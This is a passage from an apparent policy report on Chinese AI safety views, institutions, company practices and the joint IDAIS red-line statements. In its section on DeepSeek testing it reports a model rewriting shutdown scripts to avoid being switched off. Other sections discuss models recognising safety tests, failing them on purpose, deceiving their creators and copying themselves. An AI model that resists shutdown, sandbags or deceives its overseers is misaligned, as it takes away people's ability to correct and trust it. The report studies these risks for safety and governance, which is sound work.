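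Translation is a bigger problem when differences are small. KPMG had one translator put each question into the local language and another translate it back, which catches mistranslations but not differences in how people use a scale. KPMG counts anyone who is concerned "to a moderate extent" or more as concerned. If Chinese respondents treated "moderate" as a slightly stronger word than Americans did, that alone could produce much of the 8-point gap.

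Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI", a more familiar term. "Frontier AI" describes today's best models, whereas "transformative AI" usually means future systems that would change the whole economy. A student could easily worry about those future systems but not about today's models. Questions about AI safety rules are ambiguous too, because *anquan* ("safety") also covers national security, so a respondent might be supporting protection from foreign spies.

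Fear of giving the wrong political answer is the hardest effect to measure. The student survey was anonymous, but respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid 3 to 20 yuan. Corvino and Li consider the questions on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States the most sensitive, and the majority answer to each agreed with official policy. The KPMG study's question about safeguards carries the same risk, because calling the safeguards inadequate means criticising the government that wrote them.

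The question about extinction was less political in 2024, so caution probably affected the answers less. It may still have had some effect, since students had little official support for saying that AI might destroy humanity. That changed in November 2026, when *Qiushi* printed the same warning. If a new survey found more worry among Chinese students, it would be hard to tell whether they had become more worried about AI or less cautious in their answers.

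Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements, and the other half the same list with one sensitive statement added. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular statement. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. This would be a good way to measure how many people think Chinese safeguards are adequate.

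### Which explanations researchers have tested

Trust in institutions is the explanation with the best statistical support. KPMG's researchers modelled how four possible influences relate to trust in AI, using pooled data from all 47 countries. The strength of the link was 0.62 for confidence in laws and institutions, 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and only minus 0.08 for concern about risks. This means that worried people trusted AI almost as much as others did, after accounting for the other three influences.

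Most people in China have at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI, whereas half or more of Americans do not. In Ipsos's spring 2025 survey, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country in Stanford HAI's chart, which does not include China. But Pew found that same spring that 44 per cent trusted it to regulate AI effectively, so neither figure is conclusive.

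The KPMG model also does not test whether trust in institutions explains the gap between China and the United States. It shows that people who trust institutions tend to trust AI, but not which causes which. Part of the link is nearly true by definition, since believing that companies and governments will use AI well is close to trusting AI. The model also explains trust in AI rather than fear of extinction. A better test would compare Chinese and American respondents who have the same confidence in institutions. If their views on AI still differed by 30 points, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

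There is also some evidence, though weaker, that Chinese respondents are optimistic because they have gained from technology. They reported more benefits from AI than the Americans did, and people who expect benefits trust AI more. Optimism is also common in India, Egypt and other countries that the study classes as emerging economies. KPMG suggests that AI may bring larger gains where it helps make up for shortages, such as a shortage of doctors. However, Chinese respondents also reported more harm than the Americans did, so a lack of harm doesn't explain their optimism.

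A related idea is that decades of fast growth taught Chinese people to expect new technology to improve their lives. This is plausible, since someone who grew up without a telephone and now uses one to pay for everything has good reason to welcome new technology. But KPMG did not include experience of growth among the influences it examined. Nigeria was the most optimistic country in the study, at 74 per cent, and has grown much less than China, though this is not a strong objection because the Nigerian sample was unusually urban and educated. Comparing Chinese people from fast-growing and slow-growing regions would be a better test.

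Media coverage is a plausible explanation for the difference between Chinese and American views, but the KPMG model does not include it. Chinese state media gave little attention to the calls for a ban, while Americans have had more exposure to a noisy public argument about extinction. To test whether coverage affects opinion, researchers would have to show similar people different coverage and measure their opinions afterwards. Otherwise they could not tell whether the news changed people's opinions or editors printed what readers already wanted.

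Culture, in the sense of a shared East Asian attitude to machines, is the least convincing explanation. In the KPMG study, 41 per cent of respondents in Japan, 47 per cent in Singapore and 49 per cent in South Korea thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. All three figures are closer to the American figure than to the Chinese one. About 70 per cent of Japanese respondents felt worried about AI, compared with 43 per cent of Chinese respondents.

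Chinese enthusiasm also depends on who is using the technology and for what. In a survey by Kostka and colleagues that ChinAI cites, 17 per cent of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30 per cent of Americans. Yet in the KPMG study, more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to use AI in the public interest. That general confidence may not extend to specific uses such as facial recognition.

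## How much weight the signatories carry in China

Surveys have reached too few Chinese researchers to show whether the signatories represent their profession. The posts the signatories hold, and what Chinese laboratories and companies do about safety, are better evidence. More and more Chinese researchers study the dangers the signatories describe. The signatories can reach senior officials but cannot make a ministry or a company act.

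### Access to officials

Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council and chaired a Ministry of Science and Technology advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms included keeping AI under human control at all times, five years before Xi Jinping used similar words in Shanghai. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and he directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. These details come from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study that draws on dozens of interviews.

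Singer and colleagues explain that professors are often the main route by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. The Party also influences professors, because university presidents are generally Party officials and keep research in line with national goals. Alex Colville argues in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the Party's aims seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. A professor with good access to leaders therefore has something to lose by pressing an unwelcome point.

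Even so, some signatories have spoken bluntly about AI risk in China. At the July 2024 Shanghai conference where he discussed data security, Andrew Yao also compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people, and said "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The conference was almost exclusively a domestic event until 2025, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Guest, 2025), so Yao was probably not speaking for the benefit of foreigners. Xi has praised Yao in a public letter, but for his scientific work rather than his warnings about AI.

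Premier Li Qiang opened the same conference in 2025 and Xi opened it in 2026. This is weak evidence of the scientists' influence, because both leaders had an industry to promote. *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng and Xue in 2026, which is stronger evidence. Like the *Qiushi* article, the interviews show that the leadership tolerates the warnings, but not that it agrees with them.

### Little authority of their own

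None of the scientists runs a leading AI company or heads a ministry. Lee divides the Chinese bodies that matter most into two groups. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration care most about control over information and society. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology care most about speed. The second group has targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Lee concludes that the people concerned with frontier risks have far less authority than either group.

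Warnings from the government and from scientists have spread differently. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about the risks of the AI agent OpenClaw. The title got more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The scientists' call for a ban on superintelligence had received little coverage in state media.

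The groups do overlap. The Cyberspace Administration supervises TC260, where Zhou Bowen chairs the working group on frontier risks. A scientist can therefore help write standards that a powerful regulator may later enforce. But Zhou, who has the most direct influence on the rules, is not among those asking for a ban.

The appeals are not binding, and the signatories usually take part in such work as private individuals. Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou all sat on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on research priorities. It lists them and their Western colleagues as contributing "in their individual capacities".

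### How CnAISDA came about

The scientists' largest institutional success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at a summit that China attended at Bletchley Park, England. Some of China's leading AI experts then wanted an equivalent, and Singer and colleagues describe how they got one.

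In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference welcomed the idea after remarks by Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. After the Central Committee called for AI oversight in July, groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one the government eventually accepted, but no official announcement came for months.

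CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Yao's other base. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, became its public champion. (MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, which is four months too late.)

Setting up a network settled the rivalry among the institutions. A new agency would have meant choosing a winner, whereas a network could include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body that tests AI products. Each kept its own work, and the Party avoided deciding who should oversee frontier AI. Canada, France and India had also chosen networks, so this choice alone does not suggest that China was less serious.

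The China Center for Information Industry Development is a surprising member. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates bodies such as the semiconductor industry association, and has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to advocate for development.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. Its launch document calls for measures that CnAISDA has no power to put in place: early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and a global ability to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.

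In June 2025 it also appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Fu said that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department provided it. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission.

The British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests models for dangerous abilities. The American institute also tested models, but its future became uncertain in early 2025, when its founding director resigned soon after Trump took office. In June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept many of its functions. Though weakened, it was still a government body with testing to do, unlike CnAISDA.

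Singer and colleagues named the Shanghai conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The conference gave CnAISDA a prominent platform but no new powers. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The conference also released China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which contained detailed safety proposals but no clear explanation of how to carry them out.

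Testing has since grown elsewhere. CAICT invited companies to register for a first round of safety assessments in 2026, as ChinAI reported, and DeepSeek hired a private organisation to test one of its models. CnAISDA is good evidence that the government wants these scientists to speak for China abroad, but there is much less evidence that it wants them to supervise Chinese companies.

### Whether the audience is foreign

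CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. A sceptic could cite this as a clear example of language chosen for foreigners. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to have a part in global discussions. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, goes further and predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

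This argument is about the government, and it can be right even if the scientists are sincere. Singer and colleagues judge that the experts behind CnAISDA appear truly worried about catastrophe. A government that wants a seat at international meetings has good reason to send people whose concern is real, because other scientists will believe them.

The foreign-audience theory also fits some official texts badly. *Qiushi* warned about human survival in Chinese, in a journal for Party members, and TC260 writes its guidance for Chinese companies. A simpler explanation is that the leadership dislikes anything it cannot control. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), argues that Beijing has little incentive to let machines get out of control if that would threaten the Party's grip. Such a government could sincerely want AI under control and still bargain in bad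 faith, for instance by demanding chips in return for safety measures it already wanted.

### More safety research

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety a month and named 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The same article reports that the edition named 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about one paper in ten.

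Output has therefore almost quadrupled in about two years. Some of the increase probably reflects the growth of AI research in general, and a paper count doesn't measure the quality of the work. But it does show that the people studying these problems far outnumber the few famous signatories.

The subjects are close to the signatories' concerns. The 2024 edition described work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on testing models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that, in its regular tests of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety stagnates".

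Concordia has some interest in presenting Chinese safety work as substantial, because it sells its expertise to companies and explains Chinese views abroad. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. Given this interest, Concordia's less flattering findings about Chinese safety work are especially useful.

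Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. In 2025 the laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a roughly 100-page report. Import AI, an American newsletter, found the report's concerns and results much like those of Western researchers. A second Shanghai laboratory, with ties to Fudan University, tested five leading open-weight models and found the first building blocks of a loss of control, Thorbecke reports. A state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

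### What Chinese companies have promised and published

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu (Z.ai) joined Western developers in promising to produce a safety framework with risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. It was the only Chinese company among the first signatories, though 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the domestic pledge on *anquan*, which 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Singer and colleagues see the pledge as China's own version of an international idea.

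The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Zhipu had still not published a framework two years after Seoul, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which had signed the domestic pledge. Signing a pledge was therefore a poor predictor of what a company would publish.

Published safety test results were scarce too. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count includes models from years when few people expected such reports. It does not cover private tests, and Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly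 tests for frontier risks without publishing the results. The count also includes no American companies, so it cannot support a comparison between the countries.

Practice improved in autumn 2026. Thorbecke lists several steps:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
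- Zhipu carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added new guardrails to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

DeepSeek's step is the most revealing because the results were unflattering. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed beforehand, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings.

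Concordia found the model less dangerous than the leading open and closed models in all five areas. It could find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself, and it had limited ability to copy or improve itself. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of the relevant tests without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Determined attempts to get round its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The worse figures matter because the model's weights are open.

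Concordia warns that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests, so its behaviour in real use might differ. The timing also limits the assessment's value as a safeguard. If the "0813" in the model's name is a date, as such numbers usually are, Concordia published its results more than three months later. The company's choice of terms suggests that it wanted more than good publicity, but it would have needed the findings earlier to base the release decision on them.

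### Ratings of Chinese and American companies

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade leading AI companies on safety. On its scale an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave these scores:

| Company | Country | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | C+ |
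| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | C |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | D |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | D- |

Three American companies scored well above everyone else. Meta and xAI scored about the same as the Chinese developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic had a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C. DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral failed, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both finished ahead of xAI. No company scored above C- for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

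The panel shares the signatories' concerns from the outset. The institute organised the call for a ban on superintelligence, and Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell were two of the seven judges in 2026. The institute now lists Zeng as a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. The index also relies largely on public documents, so companies that test in private score lower, and its evidence predates the changes of autumn 2026.

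The judges' main criticism of the three Chinese companies was that their ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. They said that deferring completely to the government was "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. But companies that follow the regulator so closely would probably also follow it on frontier risks, so Beijing could raise the standards of all three with one binding rule.

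### Money, delays, binding tests and costs

Warnings and pledges are easy to issue. Sincere concern should also show up in budgets, delayed releases, tests that companies must pass, and a willingness to accept losses for the sake of safety. By these measures, the record is mixed in both China and the United States.

Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay, described by EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign charities can pay for work in China only through a registered office or a Chinese partner, and there is no public figure for how much the Chinese government spends on frontier safety. Universities and state laboratories pay for a good deal of research, so the shortage mainly affects researchers outside them. The American government has not been generous either. It promised $11 million to an international network of safety institutes,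 but $3.8 million of that was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025.

The best-known delayed release was American. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model after it had exposed thousands of software flaws, as *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026) recounts. However, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Zhipu's staged release is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the Mythos decision, but it was a smaller step. Alibaba's closed model is weaker evidence of restraint, because a company can also keep a model closed to earn more from it.

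China looks strongest on binding tests, which also show its priorities most clearly. Chatbots must pass political tests, and AI Safety in China reported that the authorities banned AI partners for minors in 2026. No comparable rule requires companies to prove that people can shut their models down. TC260's framework and CAICT's assessments are both voluntary.

That may change, as officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system, according to Thorbecke. China's Supreme People's Court has also issued guidance under which providers of generative AI services are liable for harm only if they were at fault. But Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under the official commentary, developers and providers owe users more care as a system becomes more autonomous. This gives companies that build agents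 a financial reason to keep them under control, though a court can act only after harm has occurred.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute noted that American developers updated their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that companies respond to binding law. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and truly independent audits.

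Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example of an accepted cost. The company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A judge later put Trump's order on hold. The dispute was about military use, not the pace of development, but Anthropic risked a great deal of business to keep humans in control of weapons.

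Moonshot and DeepSeek both made real but modest sacrifices. Moonshot gave up hacking abilities that some customers would have wanted, and DeepSeek paid for findings that its competitors can quote. No Chinese company is known to have defied its own government as Anthropic did, but one that needs the regulator's approval for every launch could hardly do so in public.

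## What Chinese and Western experts have agreed together

Since October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met five times as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and issued a joint statement each time. These statements are far more detailed than the open appeals, so they are better evidence of which measures senior people on both sides will support. In 2024 the signatories wanted red lines for AI systems that copy themselves or deceive people, but by 2026 they were writing mainly about criminals and terrorists who use AI.

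### How the dialogues work

IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, in which experts talk without formally representing their governments, often with officials informed or listening. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting and have signed all five statements.

The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research organisation, and has since become independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Some of the money comes from the Packard Foundation, an American charity, whose grants page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The forum says it takes no money from AI companies.

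Yao and Zhang helped found the dialogues, and Chinese institutions co-hosted two of the five meetings: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2024, and Shanghai AI Laboratory with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in 2025. A suspicious official in Beijing could object that American charities are paying to bring American worries to China, but this Chinese involvement counts against that objection.

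The organisers invite a few dozen people, mostly computer scientists and policy scholars, with some former officials and company staff. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for Oxford (4 of whom worked at mainland Chinese organisations), 24 for Beijing (13), 31 for Venice (11) and 32 for Shanghai (15). The Shanghai signatories include two people from CAICT, which tests AI products for the state. These two can influence what Chinese testers look for, so their signatures matter more than another professor's would.

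Most meetings last about three days, but the one in Beijing lasted only two. Participants discussed the dangers and agreed on a text on the first day, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. In London, they drafted and signed their statement within three days. That is too little time to write a detailed plan for auditing AI developers from scratch, so whoever prepares the agenda and the first draft probably has considerable influence.

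Signing is optional for people who attend the meetings. More than 20 experts attended the Oxford meeting and only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting and is not listed as a signatory, but two researchers from his laboratory signed. A signature is good evidence that a person accepts the text, but it does not commit their employer or government to anything.

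The agreement is also limited evidence of what scientists in general think, because the participants were invited and those who think the danger is exaggerated had little reason to come. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who went to Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and red lines, Silicon UK reported.

### Oxford, October 2023: registration, audits and shutdown

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and released its statement just before the British government's AI summit. In the statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories warned that people could easily get round existing safeguards and that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether.

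They proposed that governments require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Independent auditors would examine the security and safety of the most advanced models, and developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave.

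If a system crossed a red line, its developer would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies. A company cannot do this with a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The signatories did not explain how anyone would find all those copies, or say what the red lines were.

They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. (Summaries of the statement sometimes mention 30 per cent and an international regulator. The text has "one third" and "an international coordination process", which could be much looser than a regulator.)

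The Chinese version is slightly firmer than the English one. In English, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese uses 将 ("will"). Under the English text, developers should satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross red lines, and the Chinese adds that they must obtain the regulators' approval. These differences may only reflect a translator's choices, but they fit poorly with the theory that Chinese scientists save their strongest warnings for foreigners.

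### Beijing, March 2024: five red lines

The second meeting supplied the missing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, which the signatories said were not a complete list:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** an AI system must be unable to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building new systems that are as capable or more so also counts.
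- **Power seeking:** no AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause heavy financial losses or comparable damage.
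- **Deception:** AI systems must be unable to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross the other red lines.

Except for the rule on power seeking, which covers what a system does, the rules mostly cover what a system is able to do. A model that could copy itself would break the first rule, on self-replication, even if it had never tried. Later writers have tended to describe red lines as limits on behaviour. The World Economic Forum (2025), for example, cites the Beijing statement as similar to its own "behavioural red lines", which forbid actions such as unauthorised self-replication.

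The signatories wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Countries would adopt matching rules, and international auditors would check a country's rules before its AI products could enter the global market. This would give governments a strong commercial reason to comply, but it would require the American and Chinese governments to let outsiders judge their regulations.

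The signatories were a broader group than in Oxford. They included Zhang Peng of Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research Li Hang, and Huang Tiejun, who prefers stronger defences to slower development. They could accept the red lines without favouring a pause, because a developer may continue as long as its models stay within them.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the Chinese officials who heard the proposal "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' account of a private conversation, and officials often express enthusiasm out of politeness.

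### Measuring whether a model can copy itself

A rule against self-copying may be harder to enforce than it looks, because a regulator would have to decide whether a new model has crossed that red line.

The regulator first needs to define a copy. One useful definition is a second instance that runs on a computer the model's developer did not provide, keeps running after the original is switched off, and performs about as well. This is more useful than counting any duplicate of the model's weights, since a model achieves little by copying a file that is never run. Because the signatories also counted new systems of similar ability, the regulator would have to choose tests to compare the two systems and decide how much worse the new one could be and still count.

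Testers could then separately measure each step a model must take to copy itself: obtaining its weights, finding a powerful enough computer, renting it or breaking into it, installing the software, and starting the new instance. The first step is trivial for a model whose weights are public, but a closed model would have to steal them from a guarded server. Two equally capable models could get different results because one company has better security.

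Testing whether a model is "able" to copy itself requires a numerical threshold. Suppose a model fails in 300 independent attempts. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this rules out a success rate above about 1 per cent, but the true rate might still be 0.5 per cent. If people ran the model a million times a day and it tried to copy itself in one run out of a thousand, it would make 1,000 attempts a day and, at that rate, succeed about five times. To be confident that the average was below one a day, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. These figures are only an illustration, but a regulator would have to choose real ones.

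The human approval condition also complicates testing. The simplest way to find out whether a model can copy itself is to tell it to, but that gives it approval. The Beijing wording requires both approval and assistance, so testers could permit the attempt without helping. This would measure whether the model can copy itself, but not whether it would do so unasked. Testing that requires a situation where copying would help the model finish another task or avoid being shut down, and where nobody suggests copying.

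Some models might also fail tests on purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the scientific report of that name, lists among its critical findings that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. The Beijing rule on deception covers deliberate failure, but a good result on copying is only reassuring if the regulator has other grounds to think the model is not hiding its abilities. Testers could retrain the model to try as hard as possible, examine its internal workings, and compare the test results with records of real use.

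Even then, the regulator would have to make a judgement. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had limited ability to copy or improve itself, and the Beijing text does not say whether limited ability is too much. Self-improvement is harder to judge than copying because companies already use AI to help build new AI systems. If a person approves a month-long research plan and AI carries it out, it is unclear whether each improvement had "explicit" approval.

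In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua's security centre, Dong wants scientists from several countries to decide together which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before a system's release, and how outsiders could check it without seeing model weights or trade secrets. Dong also thinks it would be naive to expect verification to take all the politics out of technology, because somebody still has to decide where the red lines go and where the test data come from.

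### Venice, September 2024: safety as a global public good

In Venice the participants worked on how countries could enforce the red lines and prepare for failures. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

The first is emergency preparedness. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would agree on a global contingency plan. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that countries adopted minimum measures, including registering models and setting "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. The signatories wanted this done whether advanced AI was near or far away, so people who disagreed about timing could still support it.

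The second proposal, a "safety assurance framework", is the most useful addition to the Beijing text. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A model that stayed under the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model crossed them, its developer would have to submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe, like those engineers prepare in other dangerous industries. Independent experts might have to approve the safety case before the developer could release the model or train it further. After release, automatic checks could shut a model down if people used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

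Third, governments and charities would pay for independent research on safety and verification, so that countries could check each other's claims, for instance through audits, software records or special features on AI chips.

Two versions of the text are in circulation, so the participants may have continued to revise it around the time of the meeting. In the version Gardels quotes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the research funds should eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending, which people can check. The version under IDAIS's title in a policy archive calls only for "a significant fraction", which is too vague to check. The archived version also calls for a quantitative safety case, whereas the one Gardels quotes calls for a safety case that demonstrates a low probability of harm.

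In economics, a public good is something everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a street light. Knowledge of how to make AI safe is a fair example. The Venice signatories applied the phrase to safety, which countries could share while still competing over everything else. Premier Li Qiang and Chen Yixin use similar official language when they call AI an international public good, but they mean that countries should share the technology itself.

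They asked governments to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from that competition, but the two are hard to keep apart. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a rival can learn what a model is good at from a test of its hacking ability. Cooperation on emergency plans and verification would help rivals less.

In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to "prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". This is close to the conditional ban that several of them supported a year later, though they did not specify which models the regime would cover or who could join the international body.

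### Shanghai, July 2025: systems that deceive people

The Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems already had the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples of deception. Concordia AI pointed out that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. Concordia is not a neutral observer, because its head signed the Shanghai text, but the comparison is accurate.

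The signatories called on developers to test their most advanced models thoroughly and keep monitoring them after release. They called on countries to agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also called on researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety at the end.

The Shanghai red lines are about actions that an AI system must never take, whereas most of those agreed in Beijing were about abilities it must not have. A forbidden action is easier to verify because it can leave traces in a company's records. But a rule against it takes effect only after a system has misbehaved, whereas a limit on ability could stop a dangerous system beforehand. The signatories may have changed approach partly because models were gaining the forbidden abilities and a strict limit was becoming unrealistic.

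Deception weakens the earlier proposals for audits and safety cases because they depend partly on test results. It is a good reason to research safe design, but that research may take years, and the signatories did not call on developers to stop in the meantime.

### London, April 2026: attacks by people with AI

The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, is about "non-state actors", from terrorist groups to lone individuals. The signatories said that AI makes them more dangerous by reducing the skill needed to do harm and increasing the harm a skilled person can do. They thought some damage from cyberattacks was now likely, but that urgent action could still contain it.

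They wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure and give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers found them. They said leading AI countries should develop their own ability to test models for hacking skills and share information about attacks. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release.

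In the section on biology, the signatories wrote that in two years AI had gone from performing well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on tasks such as planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. They asked companies to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open models. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, so that suppliers would notice customers trying to buy the parts of a dangerous virus.

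Some of these proposals would be uncomfortable for each government. The signatories said that delays were especially important for open-weight models. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, so the Chinese scientists accepted a measure that could hold back their own country's companies. The signatories also said that voluntary commitments were not enough, which conflicts with Washington's preference for letting companies regulate themselves.

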